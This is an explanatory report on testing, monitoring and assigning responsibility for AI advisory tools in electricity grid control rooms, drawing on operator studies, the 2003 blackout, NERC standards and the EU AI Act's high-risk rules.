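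| Trust | Use a questionnaire, and compare it with how often operators follow the tool | High trust is good only if the tool deserves it |
| Errors caught | Plant wrong advice and count how much of it operators reject or correct | An average can hide a type of error that everyone misses |
| Good advice lost | Count the correct proposals that operators reject | A sensible alternative may look like a mistake |

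Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They often also measure heart-rate variability, because the intervals between heartbeats become more regular under mental strain.

Two scales can help a company judge how ready a tool is. Technology readiness levels run from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in service. Human readiness levels, which became an American standard in 2021, use a matching nine-step scale for how well people can work with the system. An optimiser that has run on live data for a year without any operator using it might be at level 7 for technology but only level 3 or 4 for people. The company should base its next step on the lower level.

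AI4REALNET has a much more detailed test plan. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the plan's 62 indicators and 12 scenarios cover the reliability, adaptability and efficiency of AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. Perturbation agents built for each industry test how well the AI copes with failures and attacks. Separate protocols measure workload, trust and user experience on the project's shared operator interface. According to CORDIS, the plan is also meant to assess the best balance between AI and human. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* explains that the evaluation runs through two validation campaigns.

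A company shouldn't require a tool to pass on all 62 indicators. Suppose the tool is good enough on every indicator, but each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing it through bad luck. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all 62 is 0.95^62, or about 4 per cent. A team that expects some failures will start explaining them away, including those caused by real faults. It is safer to choose five or six indicators that can block a release and use the others to find out what needs work.

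### ACAT: seven scenarios and one participant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a tool called ACAT in its simulated control room. ACAT uses a neural network and a search algorithm to propose actions that would prevent a limit violation after a contingency. It was at technology readiness level 3, meaning its core function had worked in experiments but not yet in a realistic setting.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. After a training session, he worked through seven scenarios on a standard 118-node test grid. He attempted each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days. He could study a plan on one console before carrying it out on another that represented the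 live grid. He wore a heart monitor and filled in questionnaires after each trial.

The table shows his first attempt at each scenario under each condition, as reported in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. The violation score adds up how far equipment remained outside its limits on the live console.

| Scenario | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Violations left without | Violations left with |
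|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 112.69 | 8.41 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Line overloads (easy) | 417 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Overload, south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | 0 | 0 |
| Voltage collapse, west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 45.63 | 78.99 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 0.88 | 0 |

These times average 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it, but the average with ACAT includes a zero for a scenario that the participant solved from memory. If that scenario is left out, the averages are 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it. Neither difference means much, because the times come from one person who was still learning the grid, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect on time.

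In the western voltage collapse scenario, the participant used ACAT and found a plan on the study console that cleared every violation. When he carried out the plan on the live console, he left out one switching action, confident that he didn't need it, and violations remained. He gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario, including this one. A company that measured only the studied plan and the operator's self-rating would have recorded a complete success.

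The workload measures also conflicted. During the southern overload, his heart data suggested slightly more strain without ACAT, but he rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with it. He took almost twice as long with ACAT and still didn't trust it, although his final plan changed the grid about half as much as the one he made alone.

He had good reasons to distrust ACAT. It identified equipment by node numbers, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It often proposed disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting any. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself.

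Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that he often ignored the recommendations, so his similar performance with and without ACAT is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. A test with one participant can't show that a tool is ready for service. But one experienced person found the node-number problem within three part-day sessions, which is a good reason to hold such a session before the developers finish the model.

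### GridOptions: eight users and no bad advice

TenneT's topology tool shows operators a table of switching plans for the next day. TenneT evaluated the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each took part alone in the control room.

All eight participants filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small steps with the tool. Four finished without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a step. The researchers then recorded three of the eight doing a few broader tasks in their own way. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three for their especially good results in the first round, to keep unfamiliarity from affecting the results of the second, while the third had done less well.

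| Measure (scale of 0 to 100) | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the designers' expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task success score is good evidence that these operators could use the tool, because it covers the whole user group. The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence, because they come from three operators, two of whom were among the best performers. A workload score of zero also suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool performs on a difficult shift. The three operators were less enthusiastic about how well the tool's functions fitted together, and the group of eight was neutral about relying on AI.

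To get the last two scores, the researchers listed the 20 steps they expected an operator to take, from deciding to study the next day to checking the exact switches, and compared them with the recordings. Operators departed from the list only by sometimes skipping the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches the plan would use. Skipping it saves time when the plan is right, but if the tool had changed one switch in a familiar plan, they would have needed the drawing to notice.

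Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, and they suggest including some in future tests, along with more stressful conditions. The test scores therefore don't measure how well operators catch the tool's errors.

### Planting errors and counting catches

To measure how well operators catch the tool's errors, the team takes cases in which the tool gave good advice and changes something so that the advice becomes wrong. In the corridor of lines A, B and C, the team could raise the flow to 1,010 MW and still have the tool propose opening A, or enter A's limit as 500 MW so that the tool gives no warning. Operators must be able to find the information that would reveal the error. For example, if the tool wrongly shows line C in service, a colleague playing the repair crew can telephone to say that it is out.

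Operators should know beforehand that a session may include wrong advice, but not how much or when. The team should run these sessions in the simulator, never on the live grid. It should count an error as caught only if the operator stops or corrects the action before carrying it out. The team should then ask the operator why, since someone who rejects a plan because the screen looks unfamiliar hasn't found the error.

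A perfect result can still be luck. If operators catch a proportion p of errors, and each error is independent of the others, they catch all n of them with probability p^n. The lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

With eight errors, this gives 69 per cent. Operators who catch only 70 per cent of errors would catch all eight about once in 17 tests (0.7^8 = 0.058). A team that reported "all errors caught" after such a test could have operators who miss nearly a third of errors.

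| Planted errors, none missed | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One miss in 59 lowers the bound to about 92 per cent. The team would need 93 errors to show a 95 per cent catch rate with one miss.

The tests also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve in a small control room. Showing eight errors to each of eight operators gives 64 tests, but a careless operator may miss several errors and a careful one none. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors per operator and r is the correlation between one operator's results. If r is 0.1, the 64 tests count as about 38 independent ones, and the bound falls from 95 to 92 per cent. Showing all eight operators the same error weakens the evidence further, because it covers only one way in which the tool can fail.

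The bound applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Suppose 50 of 59 planted errors are wrong times that anyone could read on the screen, and nine are faults in data that also feeds the operator's other displays. Catching all 59 gives a bound of 95 per cent for that mixture, but only 72 per cent for the shared faults. Operators are most likely to miss the shared faults, so the team should plant more of them and report their results separately.

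Errors also have to be rare enough to surprise people. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a test with 64 errors needs 320 cases. At ten minutes each, as in the ACAT trials, that is less than seven hours for each of the eight operators. At a more realistic rate of one in 25, each operator would need about 33 hours. Most companies will choose the shorter test, and they should assume that operators will catch a smaller share of errors on an ordinary shift than they did in the test.

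### Whether novices can stand in for operators

Students are much easier to recruit than operators, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined whether students can replace them in experiments. Its method is to simplify the control panels and procedures until novices experience about the same kind and level of workload as experts.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 expert operators who used the same touchscreen simulator and 30 who used an older type with physical controls. The students and experts on the touchscreens gave similar workload ratings on the NASA questionnaire, and their heart and brain measurements didn't differ significantly. The two expert groups differed more in their ratings, which suggests the equipment mattered at least as much as experience. With only 18 experts in the main comparison,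 though, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and some ratings of specific mental demands did differ.

The researchers conclude that trained novices can help to identify human-factors problems. That seems right for problems such as confusing buttons, slow menus and heavy workload. But the study compared only workload, so it doesn't show that novices catch as many errors as operators. An operator may find a flow of 1,010 MW suspicious after remembering that the same plan worked yesterday at 900 MW, but a student has no reason to question it.

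Two experiments in a later NRC report, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025), did include deliberate automation errors. In both, students followed an emergency procedure at a simulated nuclear plant, alongside two researchers who played the rest of the crew. The students were told that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect.

In the experiment with 45 students, the automation was wrong in 2 of 25 steps. Each student worked once in the loop, approving every step, and once on the loop, where the automation went ahead unless they stopped it in time. They responded faster on the loop but felt more time pressure (28 out of 100, compared with 19 in the loop), perhaps because they had to watch the deadline for stepping in. Their trust in the automation was about the same in both modes.

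In the other experiment, 31 students had to approve each of 45 steps, 6 of which contained an error. They scored 94.4 per cent on the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument, but this score doesn't show how many automation errors they caught. Two of the 17 steps contained automation errors, so a student who agreed with everything would have scored 88 per cent. The average student made about 0.95 mistakes. If all of these were missed automation errors, students caught only 53 per cent of the automation errors in these steps, and if none were, they caught all of them.

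The report's measure of dependence on automation has a similar problem. Watkins and colleagues define it as how often a participant followed the automation's recommendation, but for the checking steps their formula also counts correct rejections, so it gives the same figures as the accuracy score. A student who rightly overruled the automation is therefore counted as having depended on it. A grid company can avoid this by keeping separate counts of good advice accepted, good advice rejected, bad advice accepted and bad advice rejected.

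The students also had to acknowledge gauges that fell below 20 per cent, and they noticed only 58 per cent of them. Adding a second task like this is a simple way to see how much attention people have left during the main task. In a grid simulator, the second task could be acknowledging a routine alarm or answering a telephone call from a substation.

Watkins and colleagues note that the NRC's programme hasn't examined trust among experienced operators. A grid company can reasonably use students or office staff to find faults in the screen, and keep its operators' limited time for the tests with planted errors.

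### Shadow running and limited use

Shadow running shows how well the tool works with real measurements, late forecasts and a grid model that changes every day. At first, the operators on shift shouldn't see its output, or nobody could tell what they would have done without it. Each week, an engineer compares the tool's proposals with the operators' actions and simulates both. A difference doesn't prove that either was wrong. The engineer also has to look for congestion that the tool failed to flag.

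The length of this stage should depend on the number of events, not weeks. The formula for planted errors also applies here. If the tool handles 59 independent congestion events without an unsafe proposal, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its share of safe responses is 95 per cent. A region with three such events a week would need about 20 weeks. The company may have to wait longer, because five events during one storm are closer to one test than five, and results from a quiet summer are weak evidence of how the tool will perform in winter.

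The tool starts to affect the grid during limited use. The company might allow it for one corridor, on day shifts, with an independent power-flow study of every plan before anyone carries it out. Another way to limit the first release is to use a fixed shortlist of plans that operators can learn properly, as TenneT did. The company should compare results with earlier days that had similar flows and weather, because almost any tool will look successful if a calm spring is compared with the previous winter.

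This stage needs an end date, or it can turn into normal use without anyone deciding that it should. On that date, the head of operations extends the tool's use, repeats the stage or withdraws the tool.

### Keeping the tool safe in service

Operators need regular practice without the tool to limit the loss of skill that comes with long use. For example, each operator might resolve four simulated congestion cases every quarter with the tool switched off, within the time the overloaded line can tolerate. If several operators start to run out of time, the company has to add practice or plan to bring in extra staff when the tool fails.

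Companies also tend to monitor overrides, the cases in which operators reject the tool's advice. The override rate is easy to collect and hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a year, operators who catch 70 per cent of the 40 wrong ones and reject 5 per cent of the good ones reject 76 in all. The next year, the number falls, and there are at least two possible reasons:

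| What changed | Recommendations rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 76 | 12 |
| Operators now catch only 30% of errors | 60 | 28 |
| The tool now makes only 4 errors | about 53 | about 1 |

If the override rate fell to 60, a manager who saw only that figure might mistake careless checking by operators for growing trust in the tool. To tell whether operators have become careless or the tool has improved, an engineer can re-examine a random sample of accepted recommendations. A sample of 200 should contain about six wrong ones if operators have become careless, and usually none if the tool has improved. The reasons for overrides are also worth reading, since ten rejections for the same reason may point to a constraint that the model lacks.

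A model update can make a tool more accurate on average but also introduce new errors. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, but the old version got 20 of those 30 right. Operators who had learned the old version's weaknesses won't expect the new errors. Before the switch, the team should list every case where the two versions disagree and show operators the new errors.

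How much of the testing to repeat depends on what changed:

- After a change to the model or its training data, repeat the offline tests and a period of shadow running, with the old version still in service.
- After a change to the screen or the wording of the advice, repeat the simulator sessions, including the planted errors.
- If the tool can propose a new kind of action, repeat all the stages for that action.
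- After a major change to the grid, repeat the offline tests even if nobody has touched the software.

The test cases also have to change. Developers may tune the model to cases they have seen, and operators remember planted errors, as the ACAT participant remembered his solution. The team should therefore keep some cases hidden from both groups.

Fallback means going back to a way of working that doesn't need the tool. The company has to specify what triggers it, who can order it and what operators do in the next few minutes. Any operator should be able to order it without asking permission. The older software must still run, with current data and valid logins, on equipment that wouldn't fail along with the tool. Switching also takes time. If the tool stops at 15:55 and redispatch has a 16:00 deadline, the operator has no time for a new study and needs a cautious rule prepared in advance.

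The best time to practise losing the tool is during a busy period in the simulator, because an operator may hardly notice the loss on a quiet morning. A good drill also includes a partial failure, in which the screen still looks normal but the data has stopped updating.

### A failure that nobody noticed

A failure is especially hard to handle when the screen still looks normal, as it did when FirstEnergy's alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout. According to the joint US–Canadian investigation, the software stalled at about 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up, and the software produced no more alarms. The rest of the control system kept running, so operators had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

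The main server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled software was transferred to it along with everything else, and it failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the servers at 15:08. They thought they had fixed the problem and didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working. Operators' screens had also slowed down, some taking up to 59 seconds to refresh. Control room staff recognised the problem only at about 15:42, by which time three major lines had failed.

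A second tool was out of action at MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region. An analyst had switched off the automatic run of its state estimator to correct a data problem and forgotten to switch it back on. So for part of that afternoon, MISO lacked the analysis it could have used to warn FirstEnergy.

Neither tool was AI, but a modern assistant could fail in the same way. If its connection to the alarm list breaks, "no congestion found" may look the same as a real all-clear. The remedy is a regular test with a known answer. Every few minutes, separate software sends the tool a stored case in which losing line B overloads A, and checks that the right warning comes back. The operator's screen shows the time of the last successful test, and an independent alarm sounds if one is overdue. The test has to follow the same path as real data, all the way to the screen, because a server can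 be running while the program on it does nothing useful.

After a repair, computer staff should ask an operator to confirm that a test warning has appeared before they declare the tool fixed. They should also tell the control room when the tool goes down, even if they expect to restore it in five minutes.

### When other companies use AI too

A tool can pass every test at one company and still cause problems once others adopt similar tools. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, explored this in simulations at the research organisation RAND. They modelled companies that generate electricity and companies that manage demand for groups of customers. Each company tries to increase its own payoff, but all lose when generation and consumption don't match.

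In each round, one randomly chosen player can change its output or demand. The player usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally picks a poor one. Players with AI can choose any option, while those without it can make only small changes from their current position. The researchers increased the number of AI players in steps, from one to twelve of each type, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination.

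The grid performed well while AI players were in the minority. As their number grew, more simulations got stuck in a worse state. Players with a full range of options occasionally made a large, bad move that the next player often couldn't compensate for. Bad moves by players without AI were small enough for others to correct.

Players in the model don't interpret each other's behaviour, so it doesn't support the claim in RAND's summary for general readers that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Those companies simply had fewer options. The decline appeared only when AI widened the range of options, not when it made players faster, better connected or more likely to choose the best option. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model on which they built theirs, and they describe their findings as suggestive. The findings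 are weak evidence about real control rooms, where operators can telephone each other and grid rules limit sudden changes.

The simulations still suggest testing how the tool's advice combines with neighbours' actions, which a single company would easily overlook. Suppose a line between two TSOs has 100 MW to spare after the worst contingency. At 14:00, each company's tool proposes a switching action that would send another 80 MW through it. Each plan passes its own simulation and both operators approve, but together the plans exceed the margin by 60 MW. Each company should therefore include its neighbours' likely responses in offline tests and simulator sessions. In service, the check at approval has to cover actions that a neighbour has approved but not yet carried out, so the two companies need to exchange those plans before either operator switches.

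## Who answers for a decision the model advised

When a plan causes a blackout, the audit trail shows which operator approved it. People want a named decision-maker for several reasons, and holding that operator responsible rarely satisfies them all.

### Authority, explanation and blame

Authority is the power to act, for example to open a line, refuse to open it, or order a power station to reduce its output. Somebody has to hold it before anything goes wrong. Afterwards, somebody has to explain why the action seemed right at the time. Somebody may also take the blame, which can mean a reprimand, a lost certificate, a fine or a claim for damages.

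Authority over a decision, understanding of the model's advice and liability for the outcome often fall to different people. An operator may have full authority over a line but not know why the tool ranked one plan above another. The developer who could explain the ranking has no authority over the grid. The company may pay a fine for a plan that none of its directors had heard of.

Marot and colleagues rejected a fully autonomous grid partly because they thought only humans could reasonably provide responsibility and explanations. Their argument is most convincing for authority, because the power to give orders comes from laws and agreements that recognise people and companies, not software. It is less convincing for explanations, which depend more on what the company recorded than on who acted. The threat of blame makes the grid safer only if it leads people to take more care, which they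 can do only with enough time and information.

### One bad switching plan

In this invented case, the corridor of lines A, B and C carries 900 MW, and the tool proposes its usual remedy of opening line A.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | The company installs a supplier's update without repeating the offline tests. The update stops the import of temporary line limits into the grid model that the tool shares with the operator's simulation and displays |
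| 09:00 | Engineers find a damaged joint on C and lower the line's limit from 1,000 to 850 MW in the maintenance database |
| 15:00 | The shift handover note mentions the new limit as item 9 of 14 |
| 17:40 | The tool proposes opening A and shows C's limit as 1,000 MW |
| 17:44 | The operator runs a simulation, which uses the same wrong limit, and approves the plan |
| 17:50 | Staff open A |
| 18:10 | B fails, and C carries 900 MW. The screen shows no overload |
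| 18:22 | The joint on C fails, and the city loses its supply from the north |

Moving 100 MW of generation would have avoided the blackout, because A and C would then have carried 400 MW each after the loss of B.

The operator needs to be able to show what was on the screen, which checks they made and what else was happening at the time. An approval record gives only a name and a time, so the company also has to keep the simulation results, the telephone recordings, the handover note and the list of alarms that arrived in those four minutes. It should give the operator access to these records before asking them to describe what happened, because people's memories of a stressful event are unreliable.

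The operator checked the plan, but the check could not have revealed the error. The handover note counts against the operator, though perhaps not by much. Safety investigators have a method for such cases, the substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same. A grid company can run this test in the simulator by giving eight other operators the same note and proposal. If seven of them approve the plan, replacing the first operator would do little to prevent another blackout.

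The grid company has to show that the operator had the training, time and power to refuse the model's advice, and it has to produce its release decision and change records. In this case, these records would show that nobody repeated the offline tests after the update, which is a more serious failing than overlooking item 9.

The supplier should be able to show what the update changed, how it tested the change, what it told customers and when it first heard of the fault. It would bear much more responsibility if another customer had reported missing limits ten days earlier and it had warned nobody. A grid company may not get this information after a blackout, once lawyers are involved, so the contract should guarantee access to it.

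The regulator needs records from all three, since each has a reason to emphasise the others' mistakes. The regulator should also be able to show what it asked about the tool before the blackout and which rule it is applying now.

Small changes in the facts would change who should mainly answer for the plan:

| What investigators find | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The screen showed the 850 MW limit clearly, and the operator had time to read it | The operator, although the company has to explain why the tool proposed the plan |
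| Only the handover note mentioned the limit | The company, which relied on someone remembering one item of 14 |
| The supplier knew about the fault and did not warn its customers | The supplier |
| The operator objected, and a supervisor insisted on the plan | The supervisor and the company |

### Authority and certification in North America

NERC's reliability standards place their duties on companies. In these standards, a "transmission operator" is a company, and the person on shift is a "system operator". PER-003 requires a company to staff its real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, earned by examination and kept through continuing education. TOP-001 requires the company to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its part of the grid reliable. Recipients must follow such an instruction unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

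An older standard, PER-001, explicitly required companies to give their operating staff the authority to act in real time. NERC has since retired it, so a company should state this authority in its own policy, including the right to reject the tool's advice or stop using the tool. TOP-001 still requires companies to let operators approve planned outages of monitoring and analysis equipment, so computer staff need the operator's agreement before restarting such a system.

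A certificate is evidence of general competence. The examination doesn't cover the weaknesses of a particular AI tool, so the company needs separate records of training on those weaknesses. NERC and its regional bodies fine companies, but an individual operator can lose the certificate for gross or repeated negligence.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations says the operator should have the final input. This is sensible, but auditors can't penalise a company for departing from a white paper, because it isn't a standard. The paper also deals only with authority, and the operator in the corridor case had the final input but lacked the one figure the decision depended on.

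The newer US guidance comes from the security agencies. Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, recommends the principles for AI in operational technology that CISA published with ASD's ACSC and other agencies. These principles are also voluntary. HSI, a training company, expects updated NERC guidance on AI governance within the next few years, according to its article *AI in the Control Room*.

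An opinion article on Energy Central argues that, for now, no AI agent should control a system that operates or monitors the main grid, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or definitively fix a fault in one. NERC's security standard CIP-004 requires background checks for people with access to such systems, and the author opposes any change that would let agents count as vetted staff. That seems right, because a background check can't show how software will behave. But the argument doesn't justify a complete ban on agents controlling these systems. An approval gate outside the model can block an action even if nobody can fully audit the model, although it can't correct bad advice.

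State regulators have started asking utilities how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses by 16 November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission is worried about invented answers, bias, wrong settings, cyberattacks and growing dependence on AI.

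The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. This covers a demand forecast as well as a congestion adviser, so a utility can't leave a tool out of its inventory because a person makes the final decision. The inventory gives the regulator a list of the tools in use before an accident, although it doesn't show whether they are safe. A utility would find it hard to defend its use of an unlisted tool after an accident.

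### When the EU's high-risk rules will apply

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. It calls the supplier a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer". Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI systems intended as safety components in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

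These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The official timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the same date. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only the one on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development.

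If a system was already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a state-owned TSO needs legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority. Companies also need to decide what counts as a significant change for a model they retrain every month. Routine retraining on new data probably doesn't count, but letting the tool propose a new kind of action might.

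Suppliers and users of any AI system, whatever its risk category, already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

### Whether a congestion adviser is a safety component

The high-risk rules can apply only to AI systems. An optimiser that doesn't learn from data isn't automatically exempt. The Omnibus lists AI technologies for the bodies that assess such systems, and one category is AI based on search and optimisation.

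The harder test is whether the tool is a "safety component", a term that the Omnibus redefined. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The European Parliament and Council explain that a system doesn't meet the purpose test if it is intended only to assist users, optimise, improve efficiency or automate. A congestion adviser could fit that description if its supplier sells it to save redispatch costs, but might not if the supplier sells it to prevent overloads.

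Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote them. A brochure that promises to "prevent blackouts" could therefore put a system in that category even if the contract excludes that use.

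The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They also predate the new definition. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Anyone classifying a tool should check whether that version is out and whether the electricity examples have changed.

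McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, for a tool to be high-risk under this entry, the draft also requires a member state to have designated the company using it as a "critical entity", meaning one that provides an essential service. A large TSO is an obvious candidate, but in May Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) noted that many utilities had not yet been designated. The same software could so be high-risk at one company but not at its neighbour. A company doesn't have to tell suppliers that it has been designated, but it can require compliance in the tender.

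The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, includes these for electricity:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them |
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter | Warning the control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads |
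| | Forecasting energy demand |
| | Forecasting grid imbalances, even though an error could affect stability |

The two examples in the first row are very hard to tell apart. In both, software finds an anomaly in the grid's data and a person decides what to do. The difference seems to be how closely the tool is connected to a critical function, but operators check anomalies because they may affect grid stability.

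The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself, and can't cause an outage through a false alarm. The last reason doesn't cover missed warnings, which can leave an operator unprepared.

A company also can't rely on the operator's approval to keep the tool out of the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't exempt them.

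The failure test could cover tools that their suppliers describe as only optimisers. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. That example comes from the rules on products, but the definition of a safety component is the same. The draft's test for grids is a direct link between the failure and physical harm, and it excludes the imbalance forecast for lacking one. In the corridor case, the harm required a wrong limit, an approval, the loss of B and a damaged joint. The Commission would probably call that link indirect, but a court hearing from someone injured in the blackout might disagree.

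Under the current draft guidelines, a day-ahead tool that looks for cheaper switching plans, backed by a separate security analysis, is probably outside the category. The case for exempting a real-time adviser is weaker if its supplier sells it as protection against overloads and operators have no time to check its advice another way. Software that opens switches by itself would be harder still to exclude. *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, a trade report from Bayern Innovativ (2026), describes the category more broadly, including AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching. Because these readings differ so much, a company should record why it classified the tool as it did and which version of the guidelines it used, and review that record whenever the tool's functions change.

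### What Articles 14 and 26 require

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses it. The main ones would apply to the corridor case as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | In the corridor case |
|---|---|---|
| Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly | Supplier (Article 14) | Show where C's limit came from and when it was last updated |
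| Enable them to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely | Supplier (Article 14) | Let the operator reject the plan and carry on without the tool |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Grid company (Article 26) | Train the operator on this tool and allow time for checks |
| Make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative | Grid company (Article 26) | Confirm that temporary limits reach the tool |
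| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents | Grid company (Article 26) | Stop using the tool after the blackout and inform the supplier and the authorities |
| Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Grid company (Article 26) | Preserve the 17:40 proposal and the data behind it |

A company must also inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Neither article makes the operator on shift personally liable for a bad decision. The law puts the duties on the supplier and the grid company, so the company has good reason not to limit its policy to "the operator is responsible for all decisions".

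A TSO that builds its own tool can have both sets of duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the provider as generally the organisation that develops the technology or has it developed. A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, if an engineer connects an ordinary chatbot to live grid data and lets it advise on emergency shutdowns, the company could take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use.

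The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but the right doesn't cover critical infrastructure. A household that loses power can't use it to find out why the tool recommended opening line A. Any explanation has to come through energy regulation, the courts or the company's own investigation.

### The moral crumple zone

The strongest criticism of putting a person in the loop is that it may do more to protect the company and the supplier than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation.

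One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. The control panel misled the crew, who held on to a wrong explanation of the reactor's condition. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the panel appeared to show that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. People who describe the accident as operator error give too little weight to the role of the panel's designers.

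A later case fits the argument even better. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, the predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely fails. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

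In the corridor case, investigators could just as easily write "operator approved unsafe plan" in the report and close the investigation. Experiments in other fields suggest that even experts miss many of a machine's errors. If a company knows this and still treats the operator's approval as its main defence, it has in effect decided in advance that the operator will take the blame.

Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Major grid investigations have often examined causes outside the control room. After the 2003 blackout, the joint US–Canadian investigation found fault mainly with companies and their procedures. It also recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines, because an operator who fears punishment may wait too long. Smaller incidents get less attention, though,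 and a manager can still blame an operator informally by withholding a promotion or moving them to another desk.

### What makes the operator's responsibility fair

Defenders of human control can answer Elish by giving operators real control over the decisions they sign for. Operators need to be able to reject a plan without asking a supervisor or suffering for it later. A written policy is weak evidence of this. A company makes a stronger case if it can point to several recent rejections, including some that turned out to be wrong, and show that nobody punished the operators.

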